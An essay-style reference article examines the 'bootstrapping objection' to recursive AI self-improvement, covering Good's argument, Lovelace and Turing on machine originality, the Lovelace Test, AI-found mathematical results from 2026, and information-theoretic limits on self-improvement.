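# Whether AI systems could invent themselves: the bootstrapping objection to recursive self-improvement

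## The objection and the ideas it rests on

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which are then better at producing the next. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in the 1960s, and it remained a thought experiment for about half a century. Several AI companies now aim for it. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a firm that hands a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people.

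The bootstrapping objection is the argument that recursive self-improvement cannot start, or cannot last, because an AI system cannot raise itself above what its builders designed. The name comes from the image of people lifting themselves off the ground by their own bootstraps. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reported "a fairly strong following" in AI and cognitive science for the dictum that unbounded self-improvement is a fallacy, the "bootstrap fallacy". The dictum came from decades of experience with learning programs that improved for a while and then stalled. Hall disagreed with it, but the phrase stayed in use, and Yampolskiy (2015) listed it among the keywords of a survey of self-improving software.

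### Good's argument

One of Good's early sketches of the idea was a short essay. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, supposed that engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense they could then probably match a human baby, and for a little more the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The essay also contains two early forms of the objection. One was a cliché of computing symposia, that "a computer will do only what it is programmed to do", which Good thought was wearing thin. The other was a possible "ceiling" to the intelligence of machines, and Good put the odds against it. (Good's guess for the date of all this was 1978.)

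The version that later writers quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes up a single paragraph, and the philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the steps that Good had left out. As numbered premises it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
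2. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is better at it than people are.
4. A machine that designs machines better than its own designers do can design one better than itself.
5. The new machine stands to the first as the first stood to its human designers, so premise 4 applies again, and to every machine after that.
6. If each machine does what it is able to do, a series of ever more intelligent machines follows.

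The bootstrapping objection attacks premise 4. Chalmers reached that premise in two steps. First, the machine is better than people at design, so it can design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Second, people designed the machine, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The second step is sound if the first is. The problem is in the first step, because being better at design might only mean producing the same designs faster, more cheaply or with fewer faults. Better design ability leads to a more intelligent machine only if a more intelligent design exists and the designing machine can find and recognise it.

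Other objections concern different parts of the argument. Chalmers noted that the argument assumes intelligence can be compared between systems. He also allowed for "defeaters" such as disaster, disinclination or deliberate prevention, any of which could keep machines from using a capacity they had. These defeaters bear on premise 6. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputed the assumptions about growth.

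### How people make a current AI system

Whether premise 4 holds for current AI systems depends on how they are developed, particularly on who or what determines each part of them.

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into a prediction. Engineers choose the architecture, the pattern that connects the numbers, but the numbers start out random. Pretraining gives them useful values. A training program feeds the network an enormous body of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). The program then adjusts all the numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. People choose the text and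 set prediction as the goal, but no one writes the final numbers or can say beforehand what most of them will do.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces whole attempts at a task, such as a proof or a computer program, an evaluator scores them, and the training program makes attempts like the successful ones more probable. An evaluator is anything that rates a candidate answer, program or model. It can be a test suite, a proof checker, a learned judge or a person. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, reserve the word "verifier" for evaluators with guarantees of soundness and call learned evaluators without them "judges". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check with a number of recent gains in coding and mathematics.

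People choose the evaluator and usually the tasks, although in some methods a model writes the tasks or acts as the evaluator. The model being trained produces the attempts. If an attempt contains a solution that nobody showed the model, and the evaluator scores it highly, training reinforces that solution along with the familiar ones.

A model alone only turns input into output. To act, it needs surrounding software, which engineers call a harness or scaffolding. The harness consists of standing instructions, tools such as a code interpreter, a memory, and rules for when to stop. An agent is a model and a harness running together in a loop of observing results and choosing the next step. Developers decide what the first harness contains, but an agent can edit it because it is ordinary text and code. Chen and colleagues regard such editing as the most concrete case of an agent rewriting itself.

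### The objection in its own best terms

Defenders of the objection start from the fact that people choose the architecture, the training data, the goal and the test, and that everything afterwards is computation on those choices. A model that writes a good program draws on programs that people wrote, and its program counts as good only because it passes a test that people picked. They conclude that everything in a model's output came from people. On their view, a model that helps train a successor passes on part of this human material, and further rounds can refine or recombine the material but never add to it.

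Pickering (2026), in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, grants that AI plays a large part in AI development. AI systems generate and filter training data, write and debug training code, look for weaknesses in new models and pass on what they have learned to smaller ones. People still select the objectives, define the training loop and check the data against something outside the model. Pickering calls this arrangement "assisted optimization".

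The mathematician Klainerman (2026) takes the point further in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Klainerman wrote weeks after OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and the argument does not depend on AI being weak. Klainerman argues that present systems improve against objectives that people supply, such as predicting the next token or writing faster code. Such optimisation can produce unexpected abilities "within a prescribed space of possibilities", but the great changes in science, on Klainerman's account, altered the space. A training program follows a gradient, the direction of small change that most quickly improves a score. Klainerman asks, "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?", suggesting that no series of small, measurable improvements leads from the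 one theory to the other. Klainerman wants the people who predict an intelligence explosion to explain how optimisation could produce such a change.

Unlike proponents of cruder versions of the objection, Klainerman accepts that existing programs can propose and test changes to their own code without a person approving each one, and that some of these changes make later ones easier. Klainerman objects that designers fixed the objectives and evaluation procedures in advance. Klainerman compares this with attempts to make a living cell from ordinary chemicals, where laboratories can reproduce many separate functions of a cell but cannot get them to sustain one another. The comparison is a fair warning against treating success with separate components as a self-sustaining process. Because cells exist, it is weaker as an argument that no such process can exist.

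### Three claims in one

Much of the dispute comes from treating as one claim what is really three, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The origination claim is that a machine does nothing new, because everything it does came from its builders. Ada Lovelace wrote something close to this in the nineteenth century, and Alan Turing answered her in 1950. The claim is false if a machine produces even one correct result that its builders did not have and could not have read directly from what they gave it.

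Defenders of the ceiling claim accept that a machine can gain new abilities, but hold that its original design limits how far it can improve itself. The "bootstrap fallacy" is one version of this claim. Pickering makes another in part of an essay, arguing that models face a "hard ceiling" because they learn from language, which is a partial record of the world. If someone derives such a limit from the first system's design and its successors later exceed it, that refutes the claim. The limit has to be stated first, because no finite run of improvements can rule out a higher ceiling, and nobody can test a ceiling that critics raise after each advance.

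The dependence claim, the most modest, is that improvement can continue only while people keep supplying goals, judgement or other inputs. To refute it, AI systems would have to build a better successor, and that successor would have to build a better one again, with no person setting the goals, judging the results or contributing ideas. People could still supply electricity and chips, because Klainerman's own description of a self-sustaining system allows it computing resources, power and access to data.

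Evidence against one of these claims may leave the others untouched. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, came to play both far better than its engineers. The engineers cannot have put in moves they did not know, which counts against the origination claim. But AlphaZero does not refute the ceiling claim, because it improved only within a fixed framework for board games. Nor does it refute the dependence claim, since people supplied the rules and the definition of winning. The origination claim does imply a ceiling, because a machine that can do nothing new cannot rise above the level where it started. Refuting every ceiling would therefore refute the origination claim too.

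Most published research resembles AlphaZero in this respect. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria for improvement or the machinery that produces it. Nearly all the papers in their survey study the bounded kind. Success in such a study can show that a machine gained an ability, but it can hardly show that the machine no longer needs the people who chose the evaluator.

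### One program or a research loop

Neither side disputes that people built the first systems, or that no system creates itself from nothing. Good's argument begins with a machine designed by people. The thesis *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) defines its goal as an AI that, "once created", can improve itself better than its human creators can improve it. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) uses the phrase "human-seeded, AI-expanded" for an arrangement in which people specify the initial system, the constraints and the evaluation protocol, and AI processes propose and test successor designs. The two sides disagree about whether the human contribution at the start limits every later system.

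The answer may depend on what "self" means. It could mean a single program that edits its own code and runs the new version, or a research loop, the whole process that turns present AI systems, people, computing power and experiments into the next AI system. Good allowed for both in 1962. Good remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and that people could then let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

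Present practice looks much more like the loop. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a small trial that Conitzer, a computer scientist, ran as an ordinary user. Conitzer asked an AI system in one general prompt to train as large a language model as it could from scratch, and it did so with no further help. When asked to improve the small model, it tried and evaluated a range of changes, apparently with some success. The system never changed its own code or numbers. It built another, far less capable model, so the trial shows that AI can carry out many of the steps of model-building but doesn't strengthen or weaken premise 4.

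An argument about what a program can do to itself in isolation does not automatically apply to a research loop, which can take in new measurements, new hardware and the judgement of the people who work inside it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models such a loop and counts human researchers as part of the system. In that model, a loop with many people in it can still feed back strongly if they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently, and even a highly autonomous workflow can feed back weakly because its output fails evaluation or never reaches the successor.

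*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gave the idea of recursive self-improvement much of its later form, meant improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve. A program that only gets better at its task does not qualify. Whether the process must also run without people is unsettled. Anthropic applies the term to a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. If the dependence claim is true, recursive self-improvement in that sense will never arrive. Conitzer asks whether it already counts when people still handle some of the steps and AI greatly speeds up the rest, which he observes seems to be true today.

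## Whether a machine can do what its builders did not put in

### What Lovelace wrote

The claim that machines cannot originate anything is older than any working computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of an article by Luigi Menabrea on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, and added long notes. She opened Note G by warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow mathematical analysis, she said, but not anticipate mathematical truths.

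Read with the rest of her notes, Lovelace's remark is a narrower claim than the one later critics took from it. She thought the engine could produce answers that people did not already have. The same note sets out a procedure for computing an endless succession of Bernoulli numbers, which turn up in many parts of mathematics. Elsewhere she pointed out that the engine could evaluate a formula nobody had evaluated before, and that some valuable results might be out of reach by hand. She even considered making up laws for series and running the engine on them to see what came out, though she thought this little more than a philosophical amusement. On her account, people still had to supply the method. Her remark is true of a machine whose users know and write down every step, but it leaves open what happens when they do not know the steps.

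### Turing's replies

Turing (1950) answered Lovelace by agreeing with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machines she knew of gave her no reason to credit them with originality, but that this did not show that no machine could have it. He added that Babbage's Analytical Engine, with enough storage and speed, could have imitated any other digital machine. If some digital machine can originate things, the Analytical Engine could have done so too with the right program, so any limit must lie in the programs.

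Another form of the objection is that machines never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown out of what their teachers gave them. His question does not prove that machines are original, but a critic who gives a machine's work less credit because its ingredients came from outside has to explain why the same reasoning does not apply to a mathematician who learned from teachers.

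Turing's best-known reply is that machines often took him by surprise, because he worked out what to expect in a hurried, slipshod way and was frequently wrong. As it stands this is a poor argument, because a surprise that comes from carelessness is due to the observer, not the machine. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors later called the reply "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. But carelessness does not explain every case. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported, in a note quoted by Willison (2026), that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem. Knuth had worked on the problem for several weeks and knew exactly what he was looking for, but had not found it.

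Turing's more serious point about surprise was that a mind that takes in a fact does not take in all its consequences at the same moment. People tend to assume that it does, and that working out the consequences therefore adds nothing. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but nobody learns the answer just by learning the rules. If "the builders put it there" means only that an output follows from what the builders supplied, then no mathematician originated any of the theorems proved from the axioms of arithmetic, because the axioms already contained them.

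Unpredictability is still not enough for originality. Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn from its replies how to predict the next one, yet nobody would credit that program with an idea. To count against the origination claim, a result must be correct or useful as well as unforeseen.

Lovelace's wording depends on people knowing how to order a machine to do something, but Turing proposed learning machines that people could build without that knowledge. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, which seemed quicker than writing one for an adult's. Someone using a computer for an ordinary calculation wants a clear picture of its state at every moment, but the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".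 Turing expected some readers to find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical, since a machine's rules ought to describe everything it will ever do. He answered that the rules for learning stay fixed, while learning changes other rules that are more modest and temporary. In a current AI model, the training program stays fixed while the network's adjustable numbers change.

Turing also used an analogy to ask whether a machine can go on from where people leave it. An idea put into a machine might cause a brief response that dies away, like the disturbance from a neutron that enters an atomic pile below critical size. In a pile above critical size, the disturbance grows. Turing thought that most human minds are subcritical in this sense and a few are not, and he asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine. He admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

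### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci wanted a test that a merely surprising program would fail. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001) they complained that Turing's test encourages trickery, since the people who build programs for it know that they have only tried to fool the judges. Their replacement concerns the relation between an artificial agent, its output and its human designer. As *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, gives the conditions, an agent passes the Lovelace Test if and only if:

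1. The agent produces an output.
2. The output comes from processes that the agent can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced the output by appeal to its architecture, its knowledge base and its core functions.

The requirement of repeatability is meant to exclude accidents. In *The Lovelace Test Responds*, the blogger tra38 (2015) quotes the original paper's example of a robot on a car assembly line that mistakenly fixes a spare tyre to a bumper. Some designers see the result as the beginnings of a new kind of vehicle, but the robot has not originated a car. The blogger objected that the designers and programmers did not think of it either, so only the robot can be credited. However, nothing in the robot registered this position for the tyre as better than any other. Natural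 selection also works on accidents, but an organism that benefits from a copying error leaves more offspring, so the change persists. A learning system with an evaluator is closer to natural selection than to the robot. It may find a good move by chance, but it repeats the move because it scored well.

Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that the condition about explanation makes the test impossible for any machine to pass. Anyone with the resources to build an agent could, given enough time, explain whatever it did. The criticism also applies to agents that learn, because the designer can deduce what data the agent would need to produce that output.

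Whether this criticism is right depends on what counts as an explanation. An engineer can record every multiplication that a neural network performs on the way to an answer. If that record is an explanation, no program will ever pass, and the failure shows only that computers work step by step. If an explanation must instead let a person understand why the network gave this answer and not another, much of what present models do would pass, because nobody can yet explain it that way. The same output from the same network could then fail next year if researchers found better ways to study the network. Under either definition, the result depends on what the designer can explain, not on whether the output is new.

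A person has no designer, so an equivalent test for people needs a stand-in, such as a scientist with a complete map of someone's brain, a record of everything that person has seen and heard, and unlimited time. If brains work by ordinary physical causes, this scientist could explain Newton's discoveries in the same sense that an engineer can explain a network's output, and Newton would fail the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people are limited by their biology as programs are by their programming, and that it is hard to say the two limits differ in kind. People also constantly produce new sentences that suit the occasion in everyday conversation, which is origination in one ordinary sense of the word.

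An objector can reject the parallel by denying that the mind works like this. Klainerman holds that creativity draws on taste, intuition and other attributes that do not appear to reduce to algorithms, and that the mind explores a reality beyond the physical world. Someone who accepts this has a reason to treat people and machines differently, but that reason is a theory of the human mind, which needs its own defence and which the fact that machines have builders does not support.

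Riedl proposed a different test that does not involve explanation. A human evaluator picks a type of work and sets constraints, such as a story with an alien abduction and a helpful talking cat, and a referee confirms that the task is realistic for an average person. The evaluator then adds constraints until the machine fails. Riedl wrote in 2014 that no existing story generator could pass. Current language models easily handle such requests. This is a large gain in ability, but it does little to settle the dispute over origination, because a critic can trace the aliens and the cat to earlier stories.

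### Designing a learner and designing what it learns

The classic early example of a machine that surpassed its author is a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how the program scored a position by a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre. Samuel wrote the list of features but did not know how much each should count or, in some cases, whether it helped or hurt. The program found the weights through play. It compared its immediate estimate of a position with one made by looking several moves ahead, then adjusted the weights to bring the first closer to the second. It also played against a second version of itself. Samuel reported that in eight or ten hours of machine play a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it.

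Samuel designed the learner, but he did not design the weights that made it strong. He could not have done so, because he did not know them. His program also had an obvious limit. It could choose among his features and weigh them, but it could not invent a new one, and he knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. (AlphaZero later did without hand-written features.)

Samuel did not think his program refuted Lovelace. In a 1960 reply to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, he argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. Marks makes a recent version of this argument in *Machines with Minds?*, an excerpt from a 2022 book, where he says that computer programs can give surprising answers, but that these always result from the programming. On this view, the credit for anything a machine learns belongs to its designer.

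The rule gives credit to the wrong people if it is applied consistently. If whoever makes a learner gets the credit for everything it learns, then the credit for the *Principia* belongs to the parents who gave Newton his brain and upbringing and the teachers who trained him, or to evolution, which produced them all. Hall observes that many scientific concepts are very foreign to the environment in which humans evolved. Hall's examples include the theory behind the universal computer and the idea of planets moving through space. People could accept the idea of moving planets only by suppressing their native sense of up, down and solid ground. Evolution produced a brain that could learn these ideas, though none of them was built into it.

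The comparison is inexact because AI developers, unlike evolution, choose a goal and measure progress towards it. They may well deserve more credit for a model's proof than parents deserve for a child's. But the bootstrapping objection requires that the builders already had the result, and deserving credit for it does not show that they did. Samuel can take full credit for the program that beat him, even though he could not play as well as it did.

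### Three mathematical results from late 2026

Board games leave some room for doubt, because a program might win just by calculating faster at a task that people fully understand. In the last months of 2026, AI systems settled mathematical questions that specialists had been unable to answer for decades, and computer proof checkers confirmed the answers.

One of these questions concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle about switches. Each rule lists three switches with a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its listed position. The task is to find a setting of all the switches that obeys every rule, or to show that none exists. Every extra switch doubles the number of possible settings. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the number of steps needed also grows exponentially, whatever the algorithm. More exactly,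 there is some constant *c* greater than zero such that every algorithm needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest puzzles with *n* switches. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(*cn*) for every *c* greater than zero.

People supplied the question, the concepts, decades of work on related algorithms and the proof checker Lean, and they did a great deal more after the model had finished. According to 许悦 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand, check and publish the result. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, and the team produced a clearer one before release. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of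 computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that even when a computer has checked a proof, people have to examine the formal statement. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, for a weaker bound that is still subexponential.

None of these people supplied the algorithm, and two of them had conjectured that no such algorithm existed. Anthropic posted a separate refutation of that conjecture, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

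The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how quickly the number of operations needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers grows with *n*. The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ operations, and decades of work had brought the best known exponent down to about 2.37. Andreas Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI published a faster AI-generated method in October. In November it released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, so the value is exactly 9/4. Outside researchers have since re-proved the faster method. People supplied the question, the earlier methods and the proof checker, but they did not know the value, and many researchers had expected it to be 2.

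An operator is a rule for transforming the points of a space. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable complex Hilbert space, a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space, maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. People had posed the problem decades earlier without knowing the answer.

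Anthropic has described the human's part in more detail for an earlier and lesser result, a new lower bound that came out of work on the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. It tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and over a day and a half it coordinated about 60 subagents, helper processes that tested ideas numerically and reviewed one another's work. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going". Sumner supplied no mathematics but decided to continue after the 650 failures. That decision matters more to the dependence claim than to the origination claim.

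One correct result that the builders did not already have is enough to refute the origination claim, and late 2026 brought three.

### The recombination reply

An objector can accept that these results are new but deny that they are new in the way that matters. Klainerman makes the best current case for this view. When an AI system works on a famous conjecture, Klainerman argues, people have already posed the question, developed the concepts and built up many methods. The system can search that literature, combine techniques and test possible routes to a proof, but it has not created new concepts, questions or fields.

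Klainerman illustrates the difference with equations of the fifth degree and above. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve them. Évariste Galois then explained why some equations can be solved this way and others cannot, by relating the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Galois's idea transformed algebra, while mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof. By this standard, a machine that settles a conjecture has done at most what Abel did.

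Some evidence supports Klainerman's view. All three results answer questions that people had asked, and the ideas in AI-assisted work can also come from people. Tristan Buckmaster, who developed a mathematical research programme with Levent Alpöge and AI assistance, credits the ideas behind it to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

But a critic who makes the recombination reply gives up the origination claim. If the critic accepts that machines prove theorems people could not prove, and says only that they do nothing else new, the dispute is now about what kind of novelty a machine can reach, which is a version of the ceiling claim.

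It is also hard to say what "recombination" excludes. Every proof combines earlier statements by accepted rules, and Galois built on Joseph-Louis Lagrange's study of how the roots of an equation can change places. If any result made from human ingredients is a recombination, then Galois's theory was one too, and nothing a machine could do would count against the reply. Defenders of the reply, like those of any ceiling claim, have to say in advance what a machine cannot do.

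Klainerman's list suggests some candidates. A model might introduce a definition that mathematicians adopt because it helps with problems other than the one that prompted it, or pose a new question that specialists choose to pursue. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, has predicted that within a few years AI will produce new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible, but they agree on what kind of evidence would matter. Someone would also have to show that the new idea was not already in a neglected paper in the training data. Researchers can reduce this problem by training models only on old texts.

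The 3-SAT proof could provide some of this evidence. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. OpenAI's team plans a version that people can read in full. If mathematicians find an idea in the proof and use it elsewhere, the description "recombination" will be harder to defend.

### Why a new theorem is not yet a new capability

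Recursive self-improvement needs systems that get better at producing results, and a new result does not by itself make a system better. A capability is what a system can reliably do across a class of tasks, and one success is weak evidence of that. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model behind its October release of mathematics about 4,000 problems. The resulting manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 of them, roughly one in eleven. That rate is better evidence of the model's capability than any single theorem from the collection.

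Finding a proof does not ordinarily change the model that found it. The network's weights usually stay fixed after training, and the proof exists only as text. In a fresh session, the model has the same chance of solving the next problem as it did before. To improve a system, the proof has to be fed back into one. Developers can add it to a successor's training data, reinforcement learning can reward the reasoning that led to it, or an agent can keep it in memory. Someone then has to test whether the changed system does better on problems it has not already solved.

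*Continually self-improving AI* lists three ways human creators limit what present models can do. Models learn new knowledge inefficiently from small, specialised bodies of text, they rely on a finite stock of human-generated data, and developers train them with algorithms that human researchers have found. A new theorem in pure mathematics adds one document to the stock of data but does not change the other two limits.

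A theorem about computation could speed up the development of AI by providing a faster algorithm, but such a theorem can be far from practical use. The 3-SAT result overturned a hypothesis that had stood for nearly thirty years, yet its algorithm solves no actual puzzle faster than trying every setting would. Szeider calculated from the paper's own parameters that the version achieving the main theorem's bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer's memory could hold a larger input.

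Matrix multiplication is more directly relevant to AI, since it makes up most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. But the exponent describes how the number of operations grows for very large matrices, and a method with a lower exponent can still be slower at the sizes chips handle in practice. The discovery will help build better AI systems only if a person or an AI system turns it into a method that is faster at those sizes and uses that method to train a successor.

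## What proofs about information and computation rule out

Some defenders of the ceiling claim cite theorems about information, search, computability and proof to argue that no machine can improve itself beyond its original design. Most of the theorems are correct, but the conclusions about AI need further assumptions, for instance that the quantity in the theorem is the same as capability, or that an AI system develops without any contact with the world.

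### How complex a closed program can become

The algorithmic complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

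Consider a program that makes no random choices and receives nothing from outside while it runs. Its starting data, such as the numbers in a neural network, count as part of the program. Anyone who has the program and knows how many steps it has taken can reconstruct its exact state by running it again for that many steps, and a short piece of software can do the rerunning. Write *K* for algorithmic complexity, *p* for the program, *t* for the number of steps, *s* for the state after those steps and *c* for the length of the rerunning software. Then

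*K*(*s*) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *K*(*t*) + *c*

The same software can rerun every program, so *c* is a constant. *K*(*t*) can grow, but only slowly, because writing down *t* takes about log₂ *t* bits. A computer that took 10^18 steps a second for a billion years would take about 3 × 10^34 steps. That number fits in fewer than 20 bytes, so all that computing could add at most 20 bytes, plus the constant, to the program's complexity.

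Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, reports a version of this bound by Mahoney, who considered a series of programs, each of which writes a better one. The first program and the number *n* are enough to reconstruct the *n*th program, so its complexity grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. A million generations add about 20 bits. Yampolskiy infers that such a series could gain very little knowledge in practice. He also cites the argument that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity, which is true apart from small terms like those above.

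The weak step in the argument is inferring knowledge from complexity. A program with access to random numbers can raise its complexity as far as its memory allows by storing them, but this makes it no more capable. A program can also become far more capable while its complexity hardly changes, as chess shows.

### Chess endgame tables

An endgame table lists every position with a given small number of pieces, together with the result of perfect play. A program builds it backwards, starting by marking every checkmate as lost for the player whose turn it is. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if the player can move but every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the unmarked positions are draws.

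Chess endgame tables for up to seven pieces, counting the kings, take up about 17 terabytes in the Syzygy format. An earlier set, computed on a supercomputer at Moscow State University, took up about 140 terabytes and contains forced checkmates more than 500 moves long. The rules of chess and a program for building the tables fit in tens of kilobytes. Since that program generates all the tables, their algorithmic complexity is at most tens of kilobytes, or roughly a billionth of their size.

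Algorithmic complexity ignores running time, so a description counts as short even if it takes months to expand. By this measure the tables add nothing to the rules. But a computer with the tables plays every one of these positions perfectly and immediately, while one with only the rules and a few seconds to think will often make mistakes. Capability depends on what a system can do with limited time and memory, so stored results of earlier work can improve it greatly.

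The same thing can happen with any question that a computer can answer slowly. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) describes an agent that keeps adding answers to a table and uses a slow general method for questions not yet in it, so the range of questions it answers quickly can grow indefinitely.

The bound does rule out learning facts that the starting state leaves open. A closed program could not determine the genome of a virus that biologists discovered after the program started, no matter how much it computed. A research loop is not closed in this way, because it can obtain the genome by reading the biologists' paper.

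### The data processing inequality

A second theorem about information uses Claude Shannon's measure, which concerns uncertainty instead of program length. The mutual information between two things, *I*(*M*;*X*), is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose that *M* is some process in the world, *X* is data from it, and *Y* is a model that someone trains on the data. If *M* affects *Y* only through *X*, the data processing inequality applies:

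*I*(*M*;*Y*) ≤ *I*(*M*;*X*)

The proof counts the information that *X* and *Y* together carry about *M* in two ways. The total is what *X* carries plus what *Y* adds for someone who already knows *X*. It is also what *Y* carries plus what *X* adds for someone who already knows *Y*. Since *Y* depends on *M* only through *X*, it adds nothing for someone who knows *X*. What *X* adds for someone who knows *Y* cannot be negative, so *Y* carries at most as much as *X*. Zenil (2026) applies this to language models in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* and concludes that training cannot give a model more information about the process behind its data than the data contain.

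Having information is different from being able to use it. If someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and publishes the product, the product contains complete information about the primes, because no other pair of primes gives it. But finding them is so hard that much of the internet's encryption has relied on that difficulty. A program that found them quickly would be very capable, yet it would satisfy the inequality because it would add no information. Similarly, the rules determine every entry in the endgame tables, so the tables remove no uncertainty in Shannon's sense.

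The inequality also stops applying when *M* gets information about *Y* from a second source. If an agent runs an experiment on the process, or asks someone who has studied it, the original data no longer limit what the agent can know about it.

### No free lunch and the conservation of information

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorems for search. Under these theorems, all search methods that never try the same candidate twice do equally well when their performance is averaged over every possible problem. Suppose each of ten closed boxes may or may not contain a prize, which gives 1,024 possible arrangements. If all of them are equally likely, the boxes already open give no clue about the others, so no order of opening does better than any other on average.

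Yampolskiy cites the theorems to argue that searching all possible designs for minds would be infeasible, because nothing is known that would narrow the search. The mathematician William Dembski, a prominent advocate of intelligent design, worked with Robert Marks to develop a broader conclusion called "conservation of information".

William Dembski and Robert Marks compare a blind search that succeeds with probability *p* to an assisted search that succeeds with a higher probability *q*, and they call log₂(*q*/*p*) the "active information" supplied by the assistance. They argue that the better search is itself hard to find. If a collection of search methods has an average success rate of *p*, at most a fraction *p*/*q* of them can succeed with probability *q* or more, since a larger fraction would push the average above *p*. For example, if a blind search succeeds once in a million tries,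 at most one method in 500,000 can succeed half the time. Because the average is *p*, picking a method at random and then using it is no better than looking for the target at random. Applied to AI, the argument is that a machine cannot create the active information it needs to improve itself, so its designers must have supplied it.

The no-free-lunch theorems are correct, but they average over all possible problems, almost all of which have no pattern. AI design does have patterns. Similar networks tend to perform similarly, and a change that helps with one programming task often helps with others. A search that exploits these regularities can beat blind search by a wide margin. If the theorems applied to AI design in the way required for the objection to work, they would also apply to human engineers, who would have done no better by thinking than by choosing designs at random.

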